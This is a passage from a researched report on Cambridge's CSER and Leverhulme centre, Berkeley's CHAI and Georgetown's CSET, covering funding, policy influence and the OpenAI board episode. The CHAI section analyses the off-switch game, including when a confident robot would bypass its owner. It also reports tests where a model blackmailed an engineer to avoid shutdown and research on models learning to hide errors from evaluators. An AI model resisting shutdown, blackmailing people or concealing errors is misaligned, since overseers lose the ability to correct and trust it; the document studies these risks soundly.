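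Cambridge's strongest testimony about AI concerns the Leverhulme centre and comes from Cora Govett, a civil servant who worked on plans for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. She wrote that Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work, as quoted in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*. Cambridge concedes that many other organisations were lobbying for such a body, so the Leverhulme centre probably influenced its design more than the decision to create it.

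Other claims in the case studies are weaker. Cambridge credits CSER with OpenAI's decision to delay publishing some of its results in 2019, citing the malicious use report it wrote with Oxford. It also claims that the Leverhulme centre influenced OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which warns against competitive races to build AI. OpenAI staff had attended a workshop with the centre's researchers two months earlier, but they could have become concerned about races independently.

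### The Evidence Exchange

The Evidence Exchange is meant to bring government officials to researchers, whereas most institutes try to influence governments by sending researchers to advise officials. It opened on 1 February 2026 with £3.75 million from the Economic and Social Research Council, part of the national funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The Centre for Science and Policy, another Cambridge group, leads it, with CSER and six other universities as partners. According to Swansea University (2026), one of the six, the grant lasts three and a half years.

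The partners plan to offer civil servants fellowships and secondments and match them with research projects across Britain, according to Cambridge Network's *New national network 'Evidence Exchange' to enable civil and public servants*. They will also list courses and exchange schemes in one place online, so that officials do not have to search each university's website. For example, a regional emergency planner who wants to know how a long power cut would affect hospitals could find a course on it or spend time with a group already studying the question.

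The Centre for Science and Policy has experience with this approach. Its fellowships have brought more than 700 public and civil servants into contact with academics, but that figure does not show how many of them later made a different decision.

It is too early to judge the Evidence Exchange. The partners set aside its first six months for consultation, and CSER was still recruiting a researcher for it in spring 2026. In its advertisement, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), the University of Cambridge asked for someone who could design training and workshops, ideally with experience of local or regional government. The project covers research in general, so it may help CSER meet officials without leading to much work on AI.

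### Studying every risk at once

CSER studies pandemics, climate change, nuclear war, AI and large volcanic eruptions. Its researchers argue that these dangers share causes. Political polarisation, for example, makes it harder for a country to agree on how to respond to any crisis. This is much closer to the approach Carla Cremer had wanted from the Future of Humanity Institute.

This breadth can improve work on AI as well. In a 2019 chapter, Amadae and Avin examined how machine learning could make nuclear weapons more dangerous, a question that requires some knowledge of both subjects. Breadth also gives CSER something to offer politicians when they are not thinking about AI. During the pandemic, its staff could advise on biosecurity, and the contacts they made may be useful when they want to discuss AI.

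The range of subjects also makes it easy to overstate what the centre has done. Cambridge's case study prominently features climate work at the Vatican by the economist Partha Dasgupta, who chaired CSER. He helped to organise a workshop there in 2014 and encouraged the Pope to speak about climate change, which he did in an encyclical in May 2015. Dasgupta deserves credit for this, but it is little evidence of what the centre's research achieved, because CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived four months after the encyclical.

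CSER fairly clearly does less work on AI safety because it studies so many other risks. Its two most prominent papers of 2022 were about extreme climate change and volcanoes. Amadae works on nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, and only one of the two new assistant professors specialises in AI. The Leverhulme centre partly makes up for this, though it also studies subjects such as racial bias in ideas about AI. One of its projects was a competition that tested whether AI systems could adapt to unfamiliar surroundings as well as simple animals can.

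Neither centre does much technical work on AI alignment, so donors who want to make AI models obey their designers should probably give elsewhere. Donors have a better reason to choose CSER if they want governments to prepare for several kinds of disaster.

### Did integration save it?

CSER was already eleven years old when the Institute for Technology and Humanity opened, so the new structure cannot explain how it lasted that long. This weakens the case that CSER survived because Cambridge gave it a proper place in the university, while Oxford left the Future of Humanity Institute to an impatient philosophy faculty.

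Several other explanations are possible. Price held a senior chair in philosophy, so CSER had an advocate in the kind of faculty that turned against Bostrom's institute. With 14 staff, it was also less of a burden than an institute of 40. The Leverhulme centre had ten years to spend its £10 million, while Oxford's philosophers had to cope with £13.3 million from a single grant in 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also seen relations with a host university go wrong and may have known what to avoid. With only Oxford for comparison, nobody can tell which of these mattered most, or whether Cambridge's administrators were simply more patient.

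Integration may have helped CSER more recently, when Connelly left after less than two years. The centre still had shared managers and a master's course to prepare, and it appointed another director within months. At the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's suspension had left staff with nobody to negotiate for them. But Connelly left for a better job, whereas Bostrom was under investigation, and CSER has not had to face a university that wanted to get rid of it.

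## Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI: safety research in a computer science department

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, works mainly on technical alignment, which is a sideline at Cambridge. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, started CHAI in 2016. He had already co-written the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which probably made his warnings harder for other computer scientists to dismiss.

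CHAI is part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory and has members at several other universities. Most of its senior people would keep their jobs if it closed.

### Professors, students and grants

Open Philanthropy gave about $5.56 million over five years to launch CHAI. The founding team included professors at Cornell and Michigan as well as Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's staff thought new academic centres were very common in successful efforts to build a field. They hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a normal part of AI research.

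The universities employ these professors to teach and do research whether or not CHAI exists. Grants mostly pay for junior researchers. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in 2019 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in the 2020–21 academic year, according to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. If a grant ends, the professors can respond by admitting fewer students the next year, whereas an independent non-profit might have to lay off its whole staff.

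CHAI gets some of its support staff from outside the university. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, employs Russell's assistant. Open Philanthropy gave the charity $250,000 to hire engineers for CHAI, after professors and students said they could get more done with engineering help.

Oxford's philosophy faculty could end the Future of Humanity Institute by freezing its hiring and letting short contracts expire. A hostile dean at Berkeley could take away CHAI's name and offices, but the professors have tenure, which makes them very hard to dismiss, so they could continue the same research with the same students. Not everyone at CHAI has this protection. In January 2026 it advertised for an assistant research scientist at $124,200 to $156,000 a year. According to AcademicJobs' *University of California, Berkeley Jobs* (2026), the post was for one year, with any extension depending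 on performance and funding.

Under this arrangement, CHAI could still fade away without anyone closing it, because tenured professors can change subjects whenever they like.

### CHAI in 2026, and after Russell

Russell was still the director in 2026, according to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*. The executive director is Mark Nitzberg, who used to build computer vision products at Amazon. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members and 20 doctoral students, but some entries are years old. It still lists the former intern Beth Barnes as working at OpenAI, which she left long ago to found METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. CHAI's size has probably not changed much since 2022, when it counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 students and postdoctoral researchers (CHAI, 2022). Its tenth annual workshop, in June 2026, had room for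 about 250 guests, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

CHAI's funding is less certain. Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11.96 million over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates that grant to 2021, so it should run out around 2026. Neither CHAI nor the funder seems to have announced another renewal. CHAI relies heavily on Open Philanthropy, so losing its support would hurt the center. By June 2022, CHAI had received over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy and only about $900,000 from two other funders linked to effective altruism, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*.

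Russell finished his first degree in 1982, so CHAI will have to replace him before very long, although American universities cannot make professors retire at a fixed age. He advises at least 11 of the 20 doctoral students CHAI lists. He has also been important to donors. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CHAI, its staff knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

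CHAI has coped with smaller departures. When Tom Griffiths, a psychologist on the founding team, moved from Berkeley to Princeton, he remained a member. Russell's retirement would be harder to cope with, though CHAI would be more likely to shrink than to close. Berkeley would presumably hire another computer scientist, but not necessarily one who works on safety, and Russell's colleagues would have to take over his students and fundraising.

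### Why a machine might let people switch it off

Russell's central worry is that people cannot write down everything they want. In an interview with Piper (2019), *AI could be a disaster for humanity*, he recalled King Midas, who starved after wishing that everything he touched would turn to gold. A machine told only to cure cancer quickly might give millions of people cancer to test many treatments at once. Russell doubts that a list of forbidden actions would help, since people have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years and companies still find loopholes.

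His remedy is to build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, so they have to learn them from what people say and do. Researchers at CHAI call this an assistance game, because the human and the machine share a goal that only the human knows.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then one of Russell's doctoral students, worked with his supervisors on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The paper describes a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human its plan and let the human decide.

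A household robot, for example, might be about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner will be pleased, an outcome worth +10, and a 40 per cent chance that the papers matter, in which case throwing them out is worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (0.6) | Papers matter (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
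| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Letting the owner decide is best because the owner knows about the papers and will stop the robot only when it is wrong. More generally, if U is the value of the action to the human, a robot that decides alone can expect at most max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A robot that defers can expect E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller, so it has its own reason to leave the switch working.

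This assumes that the robot wants only what the human wants, that the human knows whether the action is good and chooses accordingly, and that asking has little downside. The robot must also be unsure whether the papers are rubbish. If it were certain they were, acting and asking would both be worth 10, so it would gain nothing by asking.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. If the owner makes the wrong choice one time in five, letting the owner decide is worth 3.2 instead of 6, which is still better than the alternatives. But a robot that is 95 per cent sure the papers are rubbish can expect 8.5 if it throws them out at once and only 7.4 if it asks this owner, compared with 9.5 if it asks a perfect one. It would therefore throw them out without asking. At that level of confidence, it would bypass any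 owner who was wrong more than about one time in ten.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which the robot estimates human preferences from what the human communicates. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's reasoning is limited, the robot's uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for it to leave the switch alone.

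The hardest objection is that a robot that learns by watching its owner will eventually become confident about what the owner wants, and will then have little reason to accept correction. Russell's supporters can rightly reply that a robot that knows what people want does not need correcting. But a robot can also become confident of something false, for example because its designers never allowed for people keeping old letters for sentimental reasons. People would most need the off switch in that case, and the robot would see no point in letting them use it.

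### What companies took from the idea

AI companies have adopted about half of Russell's proposal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Jan Leike helped to develop, a model's goal comes from human judgements instead of a programmer's formula. This resembles the research on learning human preferences that CHAI planned from the start. But developers usually train the model only to score as high as possible, without building in uncertainty about the score or a reason to check what people meant.

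Russell thinks this explains why chatbots flatter people. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he complained that companies train chatbots to please users, even with false answers. He argued that a system that was never quite sure of its goal could avoid this. He may be too optimistic, because a model that is unsure what its user wants can still be wrong about the facts.

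CHAI has had even less influence on other common training methods. Companies first train a language model to predict text that people have written, and many then reward it for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Neither step requires the model to be unsure about human preferences. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell believes that models trained to imitate people are likely to pick up human aims, including staying alive. He pointed to tests in which a model blackmailed an engineer who was going to switch it off. Researchers designed those tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

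If Russell is right about imitation, the off-switch game leaves out the hardest part of the problem. The robot in the game has no aims except its owner's, and nobody knows how to ensure the same of a large language model. The game usefully describes the aims a safe machine would have, but it doesn't show how to train one.

Researchers at CHAI have tried to close the gap. Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student there, has been looking for ways to make assistance games work on a larger scale. Scott Emmons, who took his doctorate under Russell, studied how human feedback can teach a model to deceive the person judging it when the model has information that person lacks. For example, a model rewarded whenever its work looks finished may learn to hide an error message. Emmons now works at Google DeepMind.

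### Where CHAI's people went

CHAI's list of 22 alumni gives a rough idea of where people go. Nine work at companies, seven of them at Google (including Google DeepMind), OpenAI or Meta. Five are professors and five work at AI safety non-profits. The list leaves out many former interns, and at least one of the companies on it, the driverless taxi firm Cruise, has since closed.

Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT. Dorsa Sadigh went to Stanford and Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton, and both work on robots that interact safely with people. A few professors like these can influence a larger group of researchers, because each trains students of their own.

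Rohin Shah works on the technical safety team at Google DeepMind. He began his doctorate on program synthesis (getting computers to write software) and joined CHAI in his fourth year, after deciding that safety was important. Berkeley's computer scientists rarely struggle to find good jobs, so the jobs alone are poor evidence of CHAI's influence. Shah's change of subject is better evidence because, although he had changed his mind before joining, CHAI let him work on safety without leaving his university.

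Others set up or joined new organisations. Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student until 2022, runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, which does research and runs events for people in the field. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI won commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving and several other funders. That is about two and a half times CHAI's five-year renewal.

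A doctorate at Berkeley takes five years or more, a long time in AI safety, and many people now enter the field through training fellowships that last a few months. A doctorate is still the usual way to become a professor.

### Russell and the politicians

Russell spends a lot of his time talking to governments. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists meetings between January and May 2023 at 10 Downing Street and the British Foreign Office, and with the staff of several American senators. One of those senators, Richard Blumenthal, chaired the subcommittee that invited Russell to testify that July, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Russell called for a federal AI regulator, which Congress has not created, and said companies should have to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

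CHAI has sometimes claimed too much. In its 2023 report, it called Russell "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, classified as high-risk in the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament added the largest platforms' systems to its draft that year, but negotiators removed them from the final version.

The report also describes a US Supreme Court case about whether platforms are liable for what they recommend. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at CHAI, had co-written a brief that was cited during the oral arguments. The judges avoided the question and decided the case on other grounds, but CHAI wrote that the court "ultimately agreed" that holding platforms liable for their users' speech was the wrong way to regulate them.

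Russell's work with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, may have had a more lasting effect. He met its officials several times in early 2023 to revise its definition of an AI system. The OECD adopted a new definition that November, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one to determine which products it covers. However, many governments and officials contributed to both texts, so Russell's influence is hard to isolate.

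Russell also founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to Sinha in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. It gives Russell a way to organise researchers beyond Berkeley, but it is too new to have much of a record with governments.

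Russell's own demands have become firmer. He told Sinha that regulators could start by banning obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without control, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists make biological weapons. In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower progress, Russell said slowing down was the wrong way to think about it. According to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he wants companies to prove a system is safe before releasing it, as aircraft makers already have to.

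This rule would be demanding, because Russell himself says nobody understands how current systems work. A regulator that insisted on proof might have to block all of them. Russell would probably accept that, since he has called for a moratorium until AI is safe, but few governments would.

### What a university cannot afford

CHAI cannot afford to train anything like the largest models. At a 2026 summit where Russell spoke, the investor Rajan Anandan put the AI industry's capital spending at a trillion dollars a year. CHAI's main grant is about $2.4 million a year, so even if Anandan's figure were ten times too high, the industry would spend more than 40,000 times as much. Some of CHAI's computing money comes in small amounts. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records a two-year grant of $1.05 million that had to cover interns' stipends and software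 as well as computing.

Academics also lack full access to the companies' models. According to Hindustan Times, Russell admitted at the same summit that the companies' leaders know their newest models better than he can, and that he could not tell from outside how far the technology had advanced. This is a serious handicap for researchers trying to make those models safe. A university researcher can send questions to a commercial chatbot, but usually cannot inspect its internal workings or repeat its training with one thing changed.

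A small group can still do important work when it has access to a system. In 2022 researchers from CHAI and elsewhere trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, free software that plays the board game Go better than any human. They found a strategy that beat it almost every time, although Russell writes in his report that the strategy is silly and that no human would fall for it. An amateur player then learned the strategy and beat KataGo himself. The work suggested that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly when someone deliberately looks for its mistakes. The researchers could do this because KataGo's developers had published it in full, which the leading AI companies do not do with their best models.

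Better access would not stop people from leaving, because the companies can offer a researcher more computing power and often several times the salary of CHAI's one-year post. Some academics do both jobs. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding professors, kept his Berkeley post while working at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Students who leave permanently can still make AI safer from inside a company, and they may have more influence there than at a university. But their employer decides which questions they study and how much they can publish.

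## Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology: a university centre built for Washington

Staff at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) write for American officials rather than trying to build safer models or train alignment researchers. The centre opened in early 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, and Georgetown called it the largest centre for AI policy in the United States.

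Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's staff checked his reputation in private conversations with defence and intelligence leaders. He also shared their interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and that August the staff recommended another $38.9 million for the centre.

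CSET belongs to Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and officials. A short report that a Pentagon office uses is a success for such a school, whereas Oxford's philosophers wanted papers in philosophy journals. CSET also hired quickly, and by August 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff, more than the Future of Humanity Institute ever had. It avoided Oxford's hiring bottleneck because Georgetown had agreed to build a new centre around the grant and the founding team included a director of operations.

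### Contracts, translations and briefings

Matheny recruited people who knew how Washington worked. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science for the CIA, and Dewey Murdick had been a senior data analyst at the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI.

CSET's best work uses sources that a busy official could not read alone. For a 2025 report, its analysts examined nearly 3,000 contracts that the Chinese military had awarded for AI-related goods and services, using language models to sort the documents. According to ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, the largest contracts went to state-owned companies, but most contracts went to private companies and universities. Officials trying to keep American technology from the Chinese military therefore have to look well beyond the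 usual defence firms.

The staff then share their findings with people who might use them. Murdick's *Letter from the Executive Director* reports hundreds of briefings and more than 80 publications in 2024. Toner told ChinaTalk that officials value CSET's reports partly because they are public. Anyone can forward a link to them, while government analysis is often classified and hard to pass on.

Some of CSET's most useful reports are simple. One explained the difference between generative AI, large language models and foundation models. Toner said an agency had told CSET that the explanation directly influenced its choice of terms for an influential policy document. She did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

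Toner comes from the AI safety community but said most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AI will soon match people at almost everything. CSET has worked far more on China, chips and military AI than on machines escaping human control. That is beginning to change. In July 2025 CSET held a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, and Toner was hiring someone to study the most advanced models.

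### Leadership and money in 2026

Toner took over from Murdick in September 2025 as interim executive director. She still had that title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but by August CSET listed her as executive director. Cara LaPointe joined as director of analysis in autumn 2025.

CSET does not publish its total budget in its annual report. Open Philanthropy's three grants came to about $102 million for 2019 to 2025, or roughly $15 million a year if CSET spent them evenly. The second grant was $8 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures, and the third was the August 2021 grant.

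CSET (2026) lists two donors who each gave at least $1 million in 2025, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm. Smaller gifts came from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, several foundations, and companies including Apple and Nvidia. Together these donors gave at least $2.4 million, and possibly much more, because CSET reports gifts in bands and the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is not on the 2025 list. It may have stopped its support, or CSET may not count instalments of an older grant as new gifts. CSET's *Funding Policy* still lists it as the only donor to have given more than $10 million overall.

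CSET announced in its report for 2023 that it would diversify its funding. This makes it less dependent on one philanthropist but brings in money from companies with an interest in its conclusions. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, which is unlikely to influence CSET's research, but it sells the chips whose export CSET studies. GovAI avoids this problem by refusing money from for-profit organisations, while CSET relies on disclosure. Its employees report outside interests to their managers, who record them in an internal register and can take an employee off a project.

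CSET also says it does not advocate for policies or lobby for particular actions. The distinction is subtle, because its researchers publish recommendations and, Toner says, work with policymakers' teams on legislation.

### From chip papers to export controls

The best-known policy connected with CSET is the American attempt to stop China from making advanced chips. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and factories need extremely precise machines to make them. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produce most of those machines. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light.

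This lets governments choose what to restrict. Software is easy to copy, and smugglers can hide chips in a suitcase. A lithography machine can be the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance, so it is much harder to obtain secretly. A country that cannot buy one may need many years to develop its own.

CSET's researchers made this case well before the government acted.

| Date | What happened |
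|---|---|
| December 2019 | Saif Khan of CSET publishes a brief on preserving the American and allied lead in AI chips |
| February 2020 | Carrick Flynn, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, publishes CSET's recommendations on export controls for AI |
| January 2021 | Khan publishes *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* |
| March 2021 | Will Hunt, Khan and Dahlia Peterson publish a report on China's progress in chipmaking equipment; Matheny joins the White House |
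| June 2022 | Matheny leaves the White House, and soon afterwards becomes head of RAND |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |

The rule of 7 October 2022 required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For processors, it covered factories using the generations of technology that the industry labels 16 or 14 nanometres or below. It also stopped Americans from helping those factories without a licence, which mattered because engineers have to install and repair the machines. A separate part restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips.

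Several people from CSET had moved into government by then. Matheny held senior technology posts in the White House for 15 months. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the technology team at the National Security Council, which advises the president. Khan also joined the council's staff during the Biden administration.

Ben Buchanan, who had led CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, is the best-documented case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and non-profits lend specialists to the government. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month. The news site Semafor called him one of the key architects of the chip restrictions.

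CSET probably influenced the rule, given the timing and these appointments. Its researchers had published the argument for restricting equipment, and some of their colleagues then worked in parts of government that could act on it, a combination few other institutes can show.

But the American government was already moving in this direction. Before CSET published its first chip paper, the first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. In 2020 the administration also restricted sales to Huawei and to China's largest chipmaker. A congressional commission on AI recommended tighter equipment controls in March 2021. That recommendation is only partly independent evidence, because the commission cited CSET's research and Matheny was a member, though one of many.

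The rule also departed from some of CSET's advice. In April 2020 Khan and Flynn had argued for keeping China dependent on chips from democracies, which requires those countries to keep selling it some. The rule cut off China's access to the best AI chips as well as the machines for making them. CSET's researchers had also stressed cooperation with allies, but the United States acted first and then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to introduce their own controls in 2023.

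Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have restricted technology sales to China. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. CSET more likely helped design the restrictions, by showing which machines mattered, who made them and how long China might need to replace them. Outsiders cannot measure how much it helped without seeing drafts of the restrictions.

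### What has happened to the controls since

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the thresholds in October 2023 to cover them. In December 2024 it extended the controls to more equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need, and restricted trade with about 140 more companies and other organisations. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world.

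The second Trump administration cancelled that broader rule in May 2025 but did not end the controls of 2022. The Washington Examiner writes that it rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which could give the impression that the 2022 controls ended too. The administration did loosen the restrictions on chips, however. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

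The equipment restrictions, the part of the policy closest to CSET's work, survived these changes and proved more durable than the chip ban. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, said in November 2025 that China still lagged significantly in chipmaking because of the American and allied equipment controls. She may well be right, but CSET has an interest in that conclusion. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau when it issued the 2022 rule, now sits on CSET's advisory board.

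CSET has continued to criticise the government's approach. In August 2026 its researcher Sam Bresnick wrote in Barron's about the administration's efforts to promote chip exports, under the headline "How America's Dizzying AI Strategy Plays Into China's Hands".

### *Decoding Intentions* and the OpenAI board

Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 while working at CSET. Her former employer, Open Philanthropy, had received a board seat when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and she joined in the year its representative left. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board that owed its duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors, so a director from a policy institute made more sense there than at an ordinary company.

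In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper examines how governments and companies can make believable promises about AI. Its answer is costly signals, actions that would hurt the sender if the promise were false. For example, a company that delays a profitable product loses money, which gives outsiders more reason to believe it cares about safety than a statement alone would.

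The paper noted that OpenAI had published an account of GPT-4's risks, but said the earlier rush to respond to ChatGPT had overshadowed this signal. It was more favourable about Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude, which it contrasted with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred elsewhere.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the paper. The New York Times reported that he reprimanded Toner and told colleagues in an email that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI, partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis.

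On 17 November four of the six directors, including Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

The paper did not cause the dismissal by itself. Toner said in 2024 that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he tried to remove her from the board. She also said he had lied to other board members in the attempt. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board. A law firm hired by OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not a dispute over product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so readers cannot see how the firm weighed the two accounts.

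Both sides had reasonable arguments about the paper. A researcher at a university should be able to criticise any company, and an analysis of AI companies' promises that left out OpenAI would have been much less useful. But a company's director knows things about it that other researchers do not. A regulator could reasonably wonder whether Toner's criticism relied on confidential information, even if she had used only public sources. Altman also had to defend the company against criticism from one of the people in charge of it.

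Toner could have left the passages on OpenAI to her co-authors or kept her name off the paper. CSET's current policy allows for this kind of recusal. Recusal would have protected OpenAI but limited CSET's research, because Toner, its specialist on AI companies, could not have written freely about one of the most important ones. A researcher who accepts a company board seat probably has to decide before joining whether to risk harming the company or limit what they write about it.

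Toner criticised OpenAI while she sat on its board, and the company's chief executive tried to remove her. The more common worry is that a researcher with ties to a company will go easy on it, as critics of GovAI feared when Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind. Georgetown's protection let Toner keep her job there, and two years later she was running the centre, but academic freedom could not keep her on OpenAI's board.

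### One funder behind several advisers

In the month that *Decoding Intentions* appeared, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would focus politicians on an AI apocalypse at the expense of present problems, and that leading AI companies with ties to the network would benefit. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) called this influence covert.

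Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government and think tanks. It is the closest American equivalent to the programmes and secondments that have brought researchers into the British government. Horizon's co-founder had worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

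Politico's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy funded staff in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had asked to help investigate AI. The economist Robin Hanson said the money for AI policy fellows was "overwhelmingly lopsided". More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

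RAND, the large research organisation Matheny has run since 2022, was the third part of the network. Politico reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. At an internal meeting that October, Matheny said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". President Biden signed his executive order on AI within days. Matheny's statement is more direct evidence of influence on the order than anything GovAI has published, though he was telling his own staff about their success.

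The concentration of funding matters even if the funder never tells anyone what to write. Suppose a Senate aide on a Horizon fellowship asks CSET and RAND how to regulate large models, and they give similar answers. The senator may think the aide and both institutions reached the same view independently, although one donor has paid for all three and probably chose them partly because it found their outlook sensible. A senator who knew this would want to hear from someone else as well.

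Open Philanthropy had answered some of these criticisms before Politico made them. It had published the size of its first grant to CSET, its reasons for making it and its doubts. It feared that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and cause premature regulation, which suggests that in 2019 it was not funding a campaign for strict rules. CSET's grant was also unusually flexible. In the announcement of the 2021 increase, Murdick said the funding let researchers follow the most important subjects without having to produce short-term results for the donor.

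Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their ideology and lets their host offices direct their work. It had placed nine congressional fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubted both effective altruism and export controls. Some have also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

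These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy gives orders. They do less to answer Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who complained that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest. He wrongly described the fellows as the AI industry's staff, when a charity pays them. But Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had also invested in Anthropic, and Horizon fellows have worked on export controls, which Anthropic supports.

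This investment is unlikely to have led to the chip controls, because CSET was writing about them in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz still had a conflict of interest while he held the shares. In 2025 he transferred his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from it personally, but if Anthropic became more valuable, his charity would have more money to spend on AI policy.

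### Republican attacks, Republican invitations

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He argued that AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy from the inside and that fellows might serve their organisations' funders instead of the public. In January 2025 he became chair of the Senate committee that handles technology. Buchanan replied to such criticism in 2026 that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts.

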